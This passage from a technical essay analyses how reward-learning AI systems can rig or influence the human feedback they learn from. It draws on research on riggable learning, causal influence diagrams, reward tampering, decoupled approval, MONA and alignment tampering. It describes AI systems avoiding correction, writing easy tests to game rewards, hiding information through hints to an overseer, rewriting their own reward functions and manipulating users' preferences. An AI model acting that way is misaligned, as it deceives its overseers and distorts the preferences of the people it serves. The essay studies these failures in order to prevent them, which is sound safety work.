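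Because the expected rewards are the same, the learner's best policy is too, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. The chess machine also has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Suppose it is already settled whether the machine's reward depends on white winning, and the coin gives the machine the matching side unless it makes the swap, in which case it gets the opposite side. The reward is then a fixed fact about the world, yet the machine still makes the swap and loses on purpose. Whether it is manipulating the goal or merely choosing a side depends on which description of the world is true, and the machine's observations are equally likely under both.

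Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is sure to score higher under every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. With two candidates, for example, unriggability means that the chance p of ending up with the first is the same under both policies. A policy that is sure to score higher under each candidate therefore also scores higher on the average weighted by p and 1 − p, so a learner that maximises V would choose it over the other.

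A riggable process offers no such protection. In the third row of the table, the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Suppose we now subtract one point under both reward functions for asking the mother.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Score under R_D | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function that the answer selects | R_B | R_D |
| Score that the child counts | 9 | 1 |

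Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother, whether the right career is banking or medicine. But the child asks the mother because it compares her 9 under R_B with the father's 1 under R_D.

In practice, a learner might simply waste time and effort influencing what it is taught. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can cook or wash, with a lever that determines which of the two counts. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, then go to the lever and set it to cooking. The trip only justifies work the robot has already done. Under either reward function, it would have scored higher by cooking the pizzas and stopping there. But without the trip, it would have stayed undecided between the two reward functions, and the pizzas would have counted for less.

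The last theorem states that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the learner into a sure loss. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another while preserving weighted averages, so if one candidate is halfway between two others, its replacement is halfway between their replacements. The histories still select the same labels, but the labels now stand for different reward functions.

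The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point one action leads to an expected reward function R₁ and another leads to a different one, R₂. The relabelling makes R₁ give 1 after the first action and 2 after the second, and makes R₂ give −1 after the first and 0 after the second. The first action selects R₁ and so scores 1, while the second selects R₂ and scores 0. The learner therefore takes the first action, even though the second would score one point more under either function.

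Some riggable learners suffer no sure loss with the rewards they actually have. In the original career example, asking either parent is free, so the child loses nothing under R_B or R_D by asking the mother. But the theorem implies that only the particular reward values prevent the loss, so a developer who changes them may cause it.

Calling it a loss also assumes that R_B and R_D are what matter. Armstrong and colleagues note that maximising V is equivalent to maximising a single ordinary reward function, which gives each history the reward its selected candidate would give. On this view, the child in the penalty example has one goal, with a reward of 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, and is pursuing it well. An observer therefore cannot tell from the combined reward function alone whether the learning process is riggable.

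### Applying the theory to people

The theory's labels, such as "uninfluenceable", depend on the learner's beliefs, which may be wrong. If a child is mistakenly certain that the parents agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable by definition, even though the career will depend on which parent the child asks. The child has no reason to prefer one parent's answer and so will not deliberately steer the outcome, but the outcome may still be wrong.

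Sensible-sounding rules can also be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Suppose a learner must work out which guard is truthful, and must adopt the goal that guard chooses once it is 99% sure. It is already 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, and the red guard will probably choose a goal that is hard to achieve. Before reaching 99%, the learner can gain by ending its enquiries or by forcing the red guard to choose a different goal.

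To rule out such tricks, developers would have to define what counts as asking. Bribes, threats and forged messages are obvious exclusions, but Armstrong (2015) also lists leading questions, ambiguous wording and questioning people when they are tired. The definition would have to distinguish these from fair questions. It would also have to connect words such as "parent" to the right things in the world, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that many uninfluenceable processes may depend on solving it.

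Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, since the learner's behaviour affects what modifications people make. This is a serious drawback. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days because it could change course after seeing how the model behaved. To make a process uninfluenceable, developers would have to settle much of it in advance, which is what they use feedback to avoid. *Reward function learning* therefore suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting in exchange for other benefits, and Armstrong and colleagues ask whether "almost unriggable" processes could be easier to revise. They also propose a repair that uses the answers a fixed default policy would have received.

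Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes that a well-designed learner would manipulate what it is taught. In a discussion under *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, he argues that the problem arises when developers train a clever system to score well according to a separate, fixed rule for estimating preferences, because the system can then learn to distort the rule's estimates. The alternative is an assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. The assistant's best policy treats this function as an unknown fact, so it has to obey conservation of expected evidence. The assistant might still misread people and give them something harmful, but it would not do so in order to change its estimate.

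The post's author replied that the outcome depends mostly on the assumptions connecting behaviour to preferences. Suppose the assistant assumes that people ask for things roughly because they value them, and predicts that someone given heroin will ask for more. It would treat that request as evidence that the person likes heroin, so supplying the drug looks like an efficient way to satisfy a preference. Shah's argument is sound within the model, but the model requires the person's reward function to stay fixed throughout the interaction. Shah agrees that the policy would no longer be the best one if preferences changed. Assistance games also leave other concerns about influence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines the trade-offs for an assistant that could interfere with what the human observes.

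Another proposal is to stop the learner from predicting how its questions will affect people. A commenter on *Reward function learning* suggested that the learner could request whichever answers would be most informative and take its current best guess about people's values as given. The author objected that when an AI asks people what they want, the AI learns about their preferences, the people learn about them too, and they also form new ones. These effects are hard to separate, and people need to form new preferences because their existing ones are often incomplete or contradictory. The commenter's design would make planned manipulation harder, but it would do less about unplanned influence, such as the confident tone that RLHF can reward even when the learner has no model of the rater's mind.

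An uninfluenceable learning process can still learn the wrong thing, or nothing at all. *Reward function learning* gives the example of a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant what to do, where the infant answers at random. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do the opposite of what the adult wants" and "do what the infant says". Any fixed reward function is also uninfluenceable, whatever it rewards. For example, if a developer permanently sets the goal as getting users to say they are satisfied, the learner cannot change that goal, but it has an incentive to alter users so that they say it.

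## When does a learner have a reason to influence its teacher?

Before anyone builds a system, researchers can check whether it would gain by influencing people. They draw its causal graph and trace the paths from its actions to its reward.

### Tracing paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the learner's choices, utility nodes are what it maximises, and chance nodes are all the other variables. Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent direct effects, as in an ordinary causal graph. An arrow into a decision node means the learner knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses.

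For a chatbot trained on ratings, a simple diagram contains two paths from the action to the reward:

action → feedback → reward

action → preference → feedback → reward

An answer can earn a good rating directly, by being good, or it can affect the rating indirectly, by changing what the person likes.

An instrumental control incentive is a reason to affect a variable because doing so raises the reward. (It describes which behaviour scores best, so a system can have one without wanting anything.) Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it with a thought experiment. Suppose the learner follows its best policy, but one variable X takes the value it would have had under some other action d. The learner has an incentive on X if this substitution changes the expected utility U, whichever best policy it follows:

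E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

A hypothetical news site can show political or apolitical posts, and the political posts make readers angry. Calm readers click on 40% of apolitical posts and 30% of political ones, but angry readers click on 60% of political posts. The site therefore gets the most clicks by showing political posts. If readers saw those posts but stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left them, they would click on only 30%. This means the site has an instrumental control incentive on its readers' mood.

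Developers rarely know such numbers in advance, so *Agent Incentives* also proves a criterion that needs only the diagram. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path runs from the action through X to utility. Without a path from the action to X, the action cannot change X, and without a path from X to utility, changing X cannot change utility. The diagram can rule out an incentive this way, but it cannot prove that one exists, because even when there is such a path, only some sets of numbers produce an incentive.

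In the chatbot's diagram, both the preference and the feedback lie on such a path. The person's preference before the conversation does not, because no arrow leads to it from the action, although controlling it would be useful to the learner.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a learner with an incentive to influence its users' preferences. The learner recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. One left-wing user, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. With left-wing users, the learner spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views. It then showed them mainly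 right-wing articles, which got few clicks at the time but made the users more likely to click on left-wing articles later. It exploited this effect with every kind of user except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect, not that real readers respond this way.

One solution is to stop the changed preference from affecting the reward. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the news example, the predicted click rate would be 30% for political posts and 40% for apolitical ones, so the site would show apolitical posts. The model must predict clicks for each post as if it were the only one offered, or the prediction will include the effect of earlier posts.

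Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, the recommender will keep withholding political articles. To update the model safely, developers would have to know how the person's preferences would have changed without the recommender.

The diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is, and they are only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of which variables affect which others. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that removing the incentive to influence one variable achieves little if another variable acts as its proxy. If angry readers also stay on the site longer, rewarding time spent there could lead to the same political posts as rewarding clicks.

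### Rocks and diamonds

The diagrams can also represent a learner whose reward function changes while it is acting. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a running example in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the robot's reward function rewards rocks instead. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the function. The robot can also change it by stepping on two tiles, which switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The robot's behavior depends on how it scores its plans.

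| What the robot maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Rewards under its current function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Rewards under its current function, ignoring later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |
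| Rewards under the intended function, inferred from the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An ordinary reinforcement learner, in the top row, has an incentive to change its reward function because of the path action → later reward function → later reward. Scoring future events by the current function removes this path. But a robot that plans for later changes still has another one:

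action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward.

If the user corrects the robot, it will start collecting diamonds, which score badly under its current function. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid correction.

The robot in the third row plans as if it will keep following its current function, although its later actions will actually follow whatever function it has by then. This removes the path, so the robot has no reason to prevent or cause a correction. It therefore does not avoid the user, who sets it to collect diamonds.

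Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. A company that may have to withdraw a faulty update, as OpenAI did, would need to be able to change the reward function. However, a learner that ignores later changes also has no reason to seek them, so if the user were standing in a far corner of the grid, the robot might go on collecting rocks.

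The robot in the bottom row uses direct learning, which treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it. The assistance games that Shah defends work this way. Feedback then affects the reward only through what the learner does with the information:

action → feedback → later action → later state → reward.

Under certain assumptions, the learner's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. Such influence is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that a learner might forcefully interrogate someone to find out what they want.

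Direct learning also requires developers to specify how feedback depends on the intended reward function. The learner cannot learn this from data, because it never observes the intended rewards. The Bradley-Terry model's assumption that people usually choose the option they prefer does not describe feedback the learner has distorted. A learner given the wrong assumption may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative that avoids this problem, in which the learner uses the reward function people would have given it under a safe default policy.

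### Three missing arrows

The guarantee for direct learning depends on three assumptions, each corresponding to an arrow missing from the diagram. The assumptions are plausible when the feedback is a number in a computer's memory, but human teachers can easily violate them.

**Feedback does not affect the world.** The diagram has no arrow from feedback to the state of the world. This assumption fails if, for example, a doctor approves a treatment that a hospital's AI assistant proposed, the approval goes into the patient's record, and nurses act on it. The assistant then has a reason to obtain the approval because of what the nurses will do, even if it learns nothing about what the patient wants.

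**Feedback reveals nothing about how the world behaves.** This assumption requires that no arrow run from the intended reward function to the state. With people, there almost always is one, because what they want affects what they do. A sales assistant could quote an absurd price to provoke a customer, since an angry reply would reveal how likely the customer is to leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender cannot meet this assumption at all. Its state is largely a record of users' clicks, and users' preferences determine what they click on. Without that record, it would have nothing to learn from.

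**Feedback does not enter the reward.** This condition fails when a company rewards a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings, which adds an arrow from feedback to reward. There can also be good reasons for the arrow. Many people find it annoying to answer questions, and a considerate assistant should treat that annoyance as a drawback. But the assistant then has a reason to steer people towards short answers, even when it would learn more from longer ones.

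The diagram for direct learning also has no arrow from the learner's actions to the intended reward function. This is the most important omission when the learner can change the teacher's preferences. If a conversation can change what someone wants, and the reward follows the new preference, the learner's actions can affect the reward through the preference without going through feedback. Better feedback would not remove the incentive to change the preference, because even a perfectly honest report would describe the changed preference.

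### Ignoring effects through delicate variables

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, accept that actions can change preferences, but alter how the learner scores its actions. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The learner gets no credit for rewards it obtains by changing the delicate part.

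Let S be the ordinary state of the world and Z the delicate state. For each action a that the learner considers, the developer also chooses a default action ā. Z_ā is how the delicate state would have developed after the default. Apart from a constant, the path-specific objective is

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the utility of taking action a in a world where the delicate state develops as if the learner had taken ā.

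In the diagram, this removes the arrows from both the action and S to later values of Z. If the arrows from S stayed, the action could still affect Z by changing S. The arrows out of Z remain, so the learner can still adapt to people's preferences. In the news example, with apolitical posts as the default, political posts would again score 30% and apolitical posts 40%. Rewarding predicted clicks from a frozen preference model is a special case of this method.

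Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The robot can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short route.

An ordinary learner pushes the person aside and earns a reward of 10. With the path-specific objective, the robot scores its plans as if the person stayed where they are now. It therefore has no reason to push them, and it takes the long route. It can still respond to the person's position, so if they fall into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route.

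In this simple case, developers could penalise barging. With a penalty of 11 points, the ordinary learner's behaviour would score −1 and the path-specific learner's would score 1. When the path-specific learner took a random action 10% of the time, which occasionally made it barge by accident, it still averaged 0.9. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down a suitable penalty, as with changes to someone's political views.

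Choosing the default is harder when the delicate state is a preference. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or assuming that it stays as it is. They tested all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Clicking made users more loyal to the service, and they became more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps of a 2,000-step run, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones.

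The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as ordinary, since earning loyalty through good service seems legitimate. They changed the score that decided which recommenders were copied, calculating it as if preferences had followed the default. Across 100 repetitions, all three versions reduced the change in preferences by the end of training. Accuracy and loyalty were about the same as with ordinary training, and using the new score made training less than 15% longer.

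But the users' preferences still changed. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, and an accurate recommender shifted them faster because it kept showing people the same topics. Removing an incentive makes a learner indifferent to its effect on people, but that effect can still be large. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. They admit that stability is hard to prove, and their own simulation lacks it.

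The objective is also hard to measure. An effect is identifiable if the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine its size. Most path-specific effects over several steps are not identifiable from experiments. Suppose a chatbot suggests joining a running club, and the default is to suggest nothing. Joining makes the person fitter, which the developers count as a benefit, but it also changes what the person enjoys, which they treat as delicate. To score the suggestion, the developers need to know how the person would fare after joining if they still had the tastes they would have had without joining. Observing this would require the same person to both join and not join.

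Developers could learn the average outcome with and without the suggestion by assigning it at random, but they could not learn this mixture that way. In a simulator, they can run the same case twice with the same random events and combine the results. With real people, they need further assumptions about how the two versions of the case are related. Even a poor estimate of the default would remove the incentive, as long as the estimate did not depend on the learner's action. But the learner might then make bad recommendations based on preferences that nobody would have had.

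### Asking about one action while taking another

Another approach lets the learner influence the feedback but prevents it from benefiting. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) provides a simulated 3D world for testing such designs. The distance between two blocks represents the number that the learner receives as feedback, so the learner can change the number by moving the blocks. The blocks can stand for a human teacher, and moving one can represent either distorting the person's report or changing their preferences.

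*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test a method in which the learner draws two actions independently from the same policy. The learner carries out one and asks the teacher to rate how good the other would be, including its long-term consequences. It learns only from that rating.

Suppose a learner can either work, which deserves a rating of 5, or tamper, which deserves 2 but adds 10 to any rating given afterwards. If the teacher rates the action the learner takes, working gets 5 and tampering gets 12. With decoupled approval, if the learner tampers half the time, tampering inflates half of the ratings, whichever action the learner asks about. The average rating is then 10 for working and 7 for tampering, so the true gap of 3 remains.

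The proof generalises this example. Let δ(k) be the true approval of the queried action k, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the change in the learner's parameters that would make k more likely. The average update is then

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

The last term splits in two because the learner draws the queried action independently of the action that causes the tampering. E[g(k)] is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so pushes towards different actions cancel out on average. This leaves the update that the learner would have received without tampering.

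In the main experiment, the robot had to collect apples. Uesato and colleagues counted a run as tampering if the feedback the robot received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Runs with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
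| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the robot could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The robot tampered as little with decoupled approval as with rewards it could not alter, where the remaining 6% must have been accidental. However, most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval, whether or not it was decoupled. Because the learner maximised the approval of each action separately, it had no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper, though it still took those that were immediately available. The detector failed because the robot learned to move the blocks in small steps that did not trigger it.

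The approval in this experiment came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people. The proof also holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. A chatbot that puts raters in a generous mood might roughly meet this condition, but one that persuades them to like long answers does not, because it raises some ratings more than others. In RLHF, pairwise comparisons already remove influence that raises both ratings equally, so decoupled approval would add little protection against the influence that does distort comparisons.

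### Tests on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA rewards each step only by its own immediate score, which includes an overseer's view of how useful the step will be later. Trained this way, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones.

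The causal influence diagram shows that under MONA, the model has no incentive to affect later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to affect the current rating. It may gain by convincing the rater that an action will turn out well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues therefore say that the method cannot prevent sycophancy, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately.

The MONA paper also reports an experiment that calculated the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, an idea related to decoupled approval. The task was to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy used the hints. MONA's protection depends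 on the overseer judging whether a step seems sensible, without looking at its results.

The quality of the overseer is therefore crucial. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied this in a small grid world where a learner can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original MONA data, an ordinary learner did this in 91.5% of runs, while a MONA learner with perfect approval never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a trained model's estimates, the best version still never blocked the camera to collect twice, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so the low completion rate may be due to too little training rather than a fundamental limitation.

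Language models can also tamper with their reward more directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models were trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some then rewrote their own reward functions in a new task, without having been trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further safety training did not eliminate it. According to the review, it is uncertain whether models would behave this way without such artificial training.

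In RLHF, a model can influence what it is taught through the answers it writes for raters to compare, without altering its reward function or even changing a rater's mind. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". About half were good answers that mentioned "AI", and the rest were worse answers that did not. They had GPT-4.1 rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the highest- and lowest-ranked answers as training comparisons.

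In 41% of these comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in only 0.12%. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance, at 36% against 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since when two answers were otherwise similar, it usually preferred the one that didn't mention AI. The raters were choosing for quality, but the reward model could not separate quality from mentions of AI, so it learned to reward both. After RLHF, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%. In repeats of the experiment with other biases, such as promoting a brand or defending the model's own existence, choosing the highest-reward answer from several samples amplified all nine biases tested.

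Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, so they have not shown that models create such links themselves. Their result does reveal a path that a diagram containing only the person's preference and feedback would miss:

model's answers → available comparisons → reward model → later behaviour.

Decoupled approval would probably not block this path, because the learner draws its questions and its actions from the same policy. Even if the raters judge every pair honestly, they can still teach the learner something they do not want.

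## When can the uninfluenced preference be recovered from feedback?

Removing a learner's incentive to influence people does not correct labels that a supervisor or an earlier model has already influenced. To use those labels, a developer has to work out what people would have preferred at the baseline. More labels of the same kind may not help, because the preference has to be identifiable from the data and the stated assumptions.

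### Three explanations for 45%

In the tax example, 45% of the mixed labels favoured the brief answer, A. Suppose the company knows that half of its raters heard the supervisor recommend B, but has no record of which half. At least three explanations fit its data.

| Effect of the recommendation | Choose A without it | Choose A after it | Share of A in all labels | Baseline gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
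| None | 45% | 45% | 45% | −0.20 |
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 45% | +0.41 |
| Strong | 70% | 20% | 45% | +0.85 |

The raters mildly prefer B if the recommendation had no effect, but clearly prefer A if it had a strong effect. With the same training assumptions as before, a model that learned the baseline preference would give A 31% of the time in the top row and 97% of the time in the bottom row.

Many other explanations fit the data too. Let p be the share choosing A without the recommendation and q the share choosing it afterwards. The company knows only that (p + q)/2 = 0.45, so the baseline p could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. If the company assumes that the recommendation pushed nobody towards A, p could still be anywhere from 45% to 90%.

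The company can separate the explanations by tossing a coin to decide who hears the recommendation and recording the result next to each label. Depending on which explanation is right, the percentages choosing A in the two groups will be 45 and 45, 60 and 30, or 70 and 20. Without the record, the company would still have only the overall figure of 45%. The coin toss is needed because the two groups might otherwise differ in what they already prefer. Suppose the supervisor briefs only the accountants, who make up half the raters, and that without the recommendation 40% of accountants and 60% of the others would choose A. The true baseline is then 50%, but the company would read it as 60% because only the others would be unbriefed.

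The groups also have to be large enough. With 100 raters in each group, chance typically moves a share by about five percentage points, half the difference between a 60% baseline and a 70% one. With 1,000, the typical change is about one and a half points.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give general conditions under which preference data have a causal meaning. They write L(x; y, y′) for the label that a rater would give if shown prompt x with answers y and y′. Each rater sees only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so nearly all of these labels are unobserved. The learner's task is to estimate the average label across raters for any prompt and pair of answers.

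Their proof needs three assumptions. Consistency means that the label in the data is the one the rater would give if shown those texts. This sounds trivial, but it fails if the same task comes in several versions and the data do not distinguish them. The absence of unobserved confounding means that the texts a rater happens to see are unrelated to how that rater would label them. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. Together they imply

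E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the average label this pair would get if all raters judged it, and the right side is the average among those who did. Positivity guarantees that some raters judge the pair, the absence of confounding makes them a fair sample, and consistency lets the learner use the labels they gave.

Positivity is unrealistic for language, because almost every long answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that the reward depends on the texts only through certain features, such as accuracy and length. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features can occur. A learner can then predict the label for a new pair from other pairs with the same features, if its data include, for example, short inaccurate answers as well as long accurate ones. The proof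 assumes the features are known, but a real learner has to discover them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two features nearly always occur together, using UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored on several qualities. They simulated a rater who gives a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. They then built training sets of 15,000 comparisons, with correlations from 0 to 0.9 between an answer's advantage in truthfulness and its advantage in following instructions. They trained the reward models on the texts and labels, but not the scores.

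On new comparisons like those in the training data, accuracy was 67% to 69% at every correlation. But on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% at a correlation of 0 to 57.8% at 0.9. Only these conflicting pairs show how the rater weighs one quality against the other. If the score differences follow a bell curve, conflicting pairs make up half of the data at a correlation of 0 and about 14% at 0.9.

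Another experiment dealt with confounding. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two sets used different kinds of prompt. A learner therefore can't easily tell whether a label reflects the rater's objective or the type of prompt. Other researchers had added labels for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgements on the helpfulness prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the objective matched the prompt in 30,000 training comparisons.

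| Objective matches prompt in training | Standard model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, matched tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

The adversarial model has a separate output for each objective, and its training discourages the shared part from encoding which objective the rater had. This helped when at least a tenth of the training examples were mismatched. When none were, all the designs scored between 53% and 55%, where guessing would score 50%. The adversarial model's accuracy on matched examples did not drop, so a developer who tested it only on data like the training set would not notice the problem.

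### How influence breaks the assumptions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider how raters and texts differ, but not a teacher who sways the raters. We can extend their framework to the tax example by treating the recommendation as part of what a rater is shown. Let w be 1 if the rater hears the recommendation and 0 otherwise. The company wants to know the average of L(x; y, y′, 0), the label each rater would give without hearing the recommendation.

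Consistency fails if the company does not record w, because the same pair of answers then comes in two versions. Recording w solves this only if all recommendations are alike. If the supervisor makes a polite suggestion to some raters and hints at dismissal to others, the company also needs to record which kind of recommendation each rater received.

It also fails if a recommendation carries over from one rating to the next. Suppose each rater judges two similar pairs, and the company tosses a fair coin before each to decide whether the supervisor makes a recommendation. Without any recommendation, 60% choose the brief answer, and immediately after one, 30% do. If the supervisor makes a recommendation before the first pair but not the second, 40% choose the brief answer on the second. Half of the second ratings without a new recommendation come from people who heard the earlier one, so the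 company observes (60% + 40%)/2 = 50% for these ratings. Even though the coin is fair, the company underestimates both the baseline share and the effect of the recommendation.

The company could avoid this by keeping each rater in the same condition throughout, or by using only first ratings. Keeping raters in one condition fails if they discuss the recommendation with colleagues in the neutral group. Waiting for the effect to wear off would work if raters were just being polite to the supervisor, but not if their taste had permanently changed.

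Confounding arises when the supervisor decides whom to brief. A learner can also cause it by using a rater's earlier feedback to choose the next question. If the learner shows more long answers to people who have praised long answers, the pairs people see depend on their tastes. The company can correct for this if it records everything the supervisor or learner used to make these choices and compares raters who are alike in those respects, such as accountants with other accountants.

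Positivity fails if everybody hears the recommendation. The data then contain no neutral labels, and no statistical adjustment can make up for their absence without further assumptions. This is a problem for influences that reach almost everyone, such as a popular chatbot that nearly all raters use. Latent positivity can fail even when some labels are neutral. If the supervisor makes a recommendation whenever one answer is long, and only then, raters never judge long answers without a recommendation, so the data can't distinguish a preference for length from obedience to the supervisor. Good answers that didn't mention AI were similarly scarce in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

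Latent sufficiency fails if a recommendation changes the raters' taste, because the reward then depends on what they have heard as well as on the text. It holds again if we include the recommendation w and any earlier recommendations that still affect their taste.

If all the extended assumptions hold, the company can recover the average neutral label. It cannot tell from that average whether the recommendation influenced raters through belief, taste or deference, or what any particular rater would have chosen without it.

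Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomised data collection as the gold standard. They also suggest active elicitation, in which the learner chooses questions that will resolve its uncertainty. It might generate two answers that differ only in length, or ask raters to explain a choice when it is unsure which feature mattered. These explanations need checking, because *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when their recorded preferences had been swapped. This also makes existing datasets harder to audit. The paper recommends repeated comparisons with consistency checks, or asking people to state their criteria before they choose.

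### Recovering preferences without a neutral condition

Sometimes there is no neutral way to ask. A form has to list one option first, and an employer has to choose some default. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) developed a method that needs only two conditions that push choices in opposite directions. They call each condition a frame, a feature of the situation that can change what people choose but not what they prefer.

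Suppose the company randomly assigns each rater to hear the supervisor recommend either A or B. Of the raters who hear B recommended, 30% choose A, compared with 80% of those who hear A recommended. Assume that no rater would choose A if the supervisor recommended B but choose B if the supervisor recommended A.

The 30% who chose A despite hearing B recommended would then also have chosen it with the supervisor's support. Because the groups are random, about 30% of all raters must be people who always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 20% who rejected a recommendation of A represent those who always choose B. The remaining 50% go along with whatever they hear. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is

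0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%.

In general, if a share Y₀ of raters choose A under the frame that discourages it and a share Y₁ choose A under the frame that encourages it, the share of consistent raters who choose A is Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁). The company can calculate this without knowing which of the raters who followed the recommendation were consistent, which it can't learn because each rater sees only one frame.

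The formula doesn't measure the preferences of the other half of the raters, who follow recommendations. The share of all raters who prefer A could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if these raters all prefer B, to 80%, if they all prefer A. Their preferences may well differ from those of the consistent choosers, for example because people who care little about an answer's length are easier to sway. With a trustworthy neutral condition, we could work out how many of them prefer A. Suppose 60 of every 100 raters choose A when nobody recommends anything. Consistent choosers make up 30 of those 60, so 30 of the 50 raters who follow recommendations must prefer A.

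Besides random assignment and the absence of contrary raters, the method assumes that people who would make the same choice under both frames prefer what they choose. This fails if a bias affects their choices under both frames. For instance, raters might favour a confident tone whatever the supervisor recommends. The method also assumes that the frame does not change the preference, which is doubtful when a teacher supplies the frame. A supervisor who mentions a real change in the tax rules has given raters a reason to prefer B, and one who changes their taste has altered the preference the company wants to measure. Goldin and Reck raise a similar concern about employees who read a default as advice.

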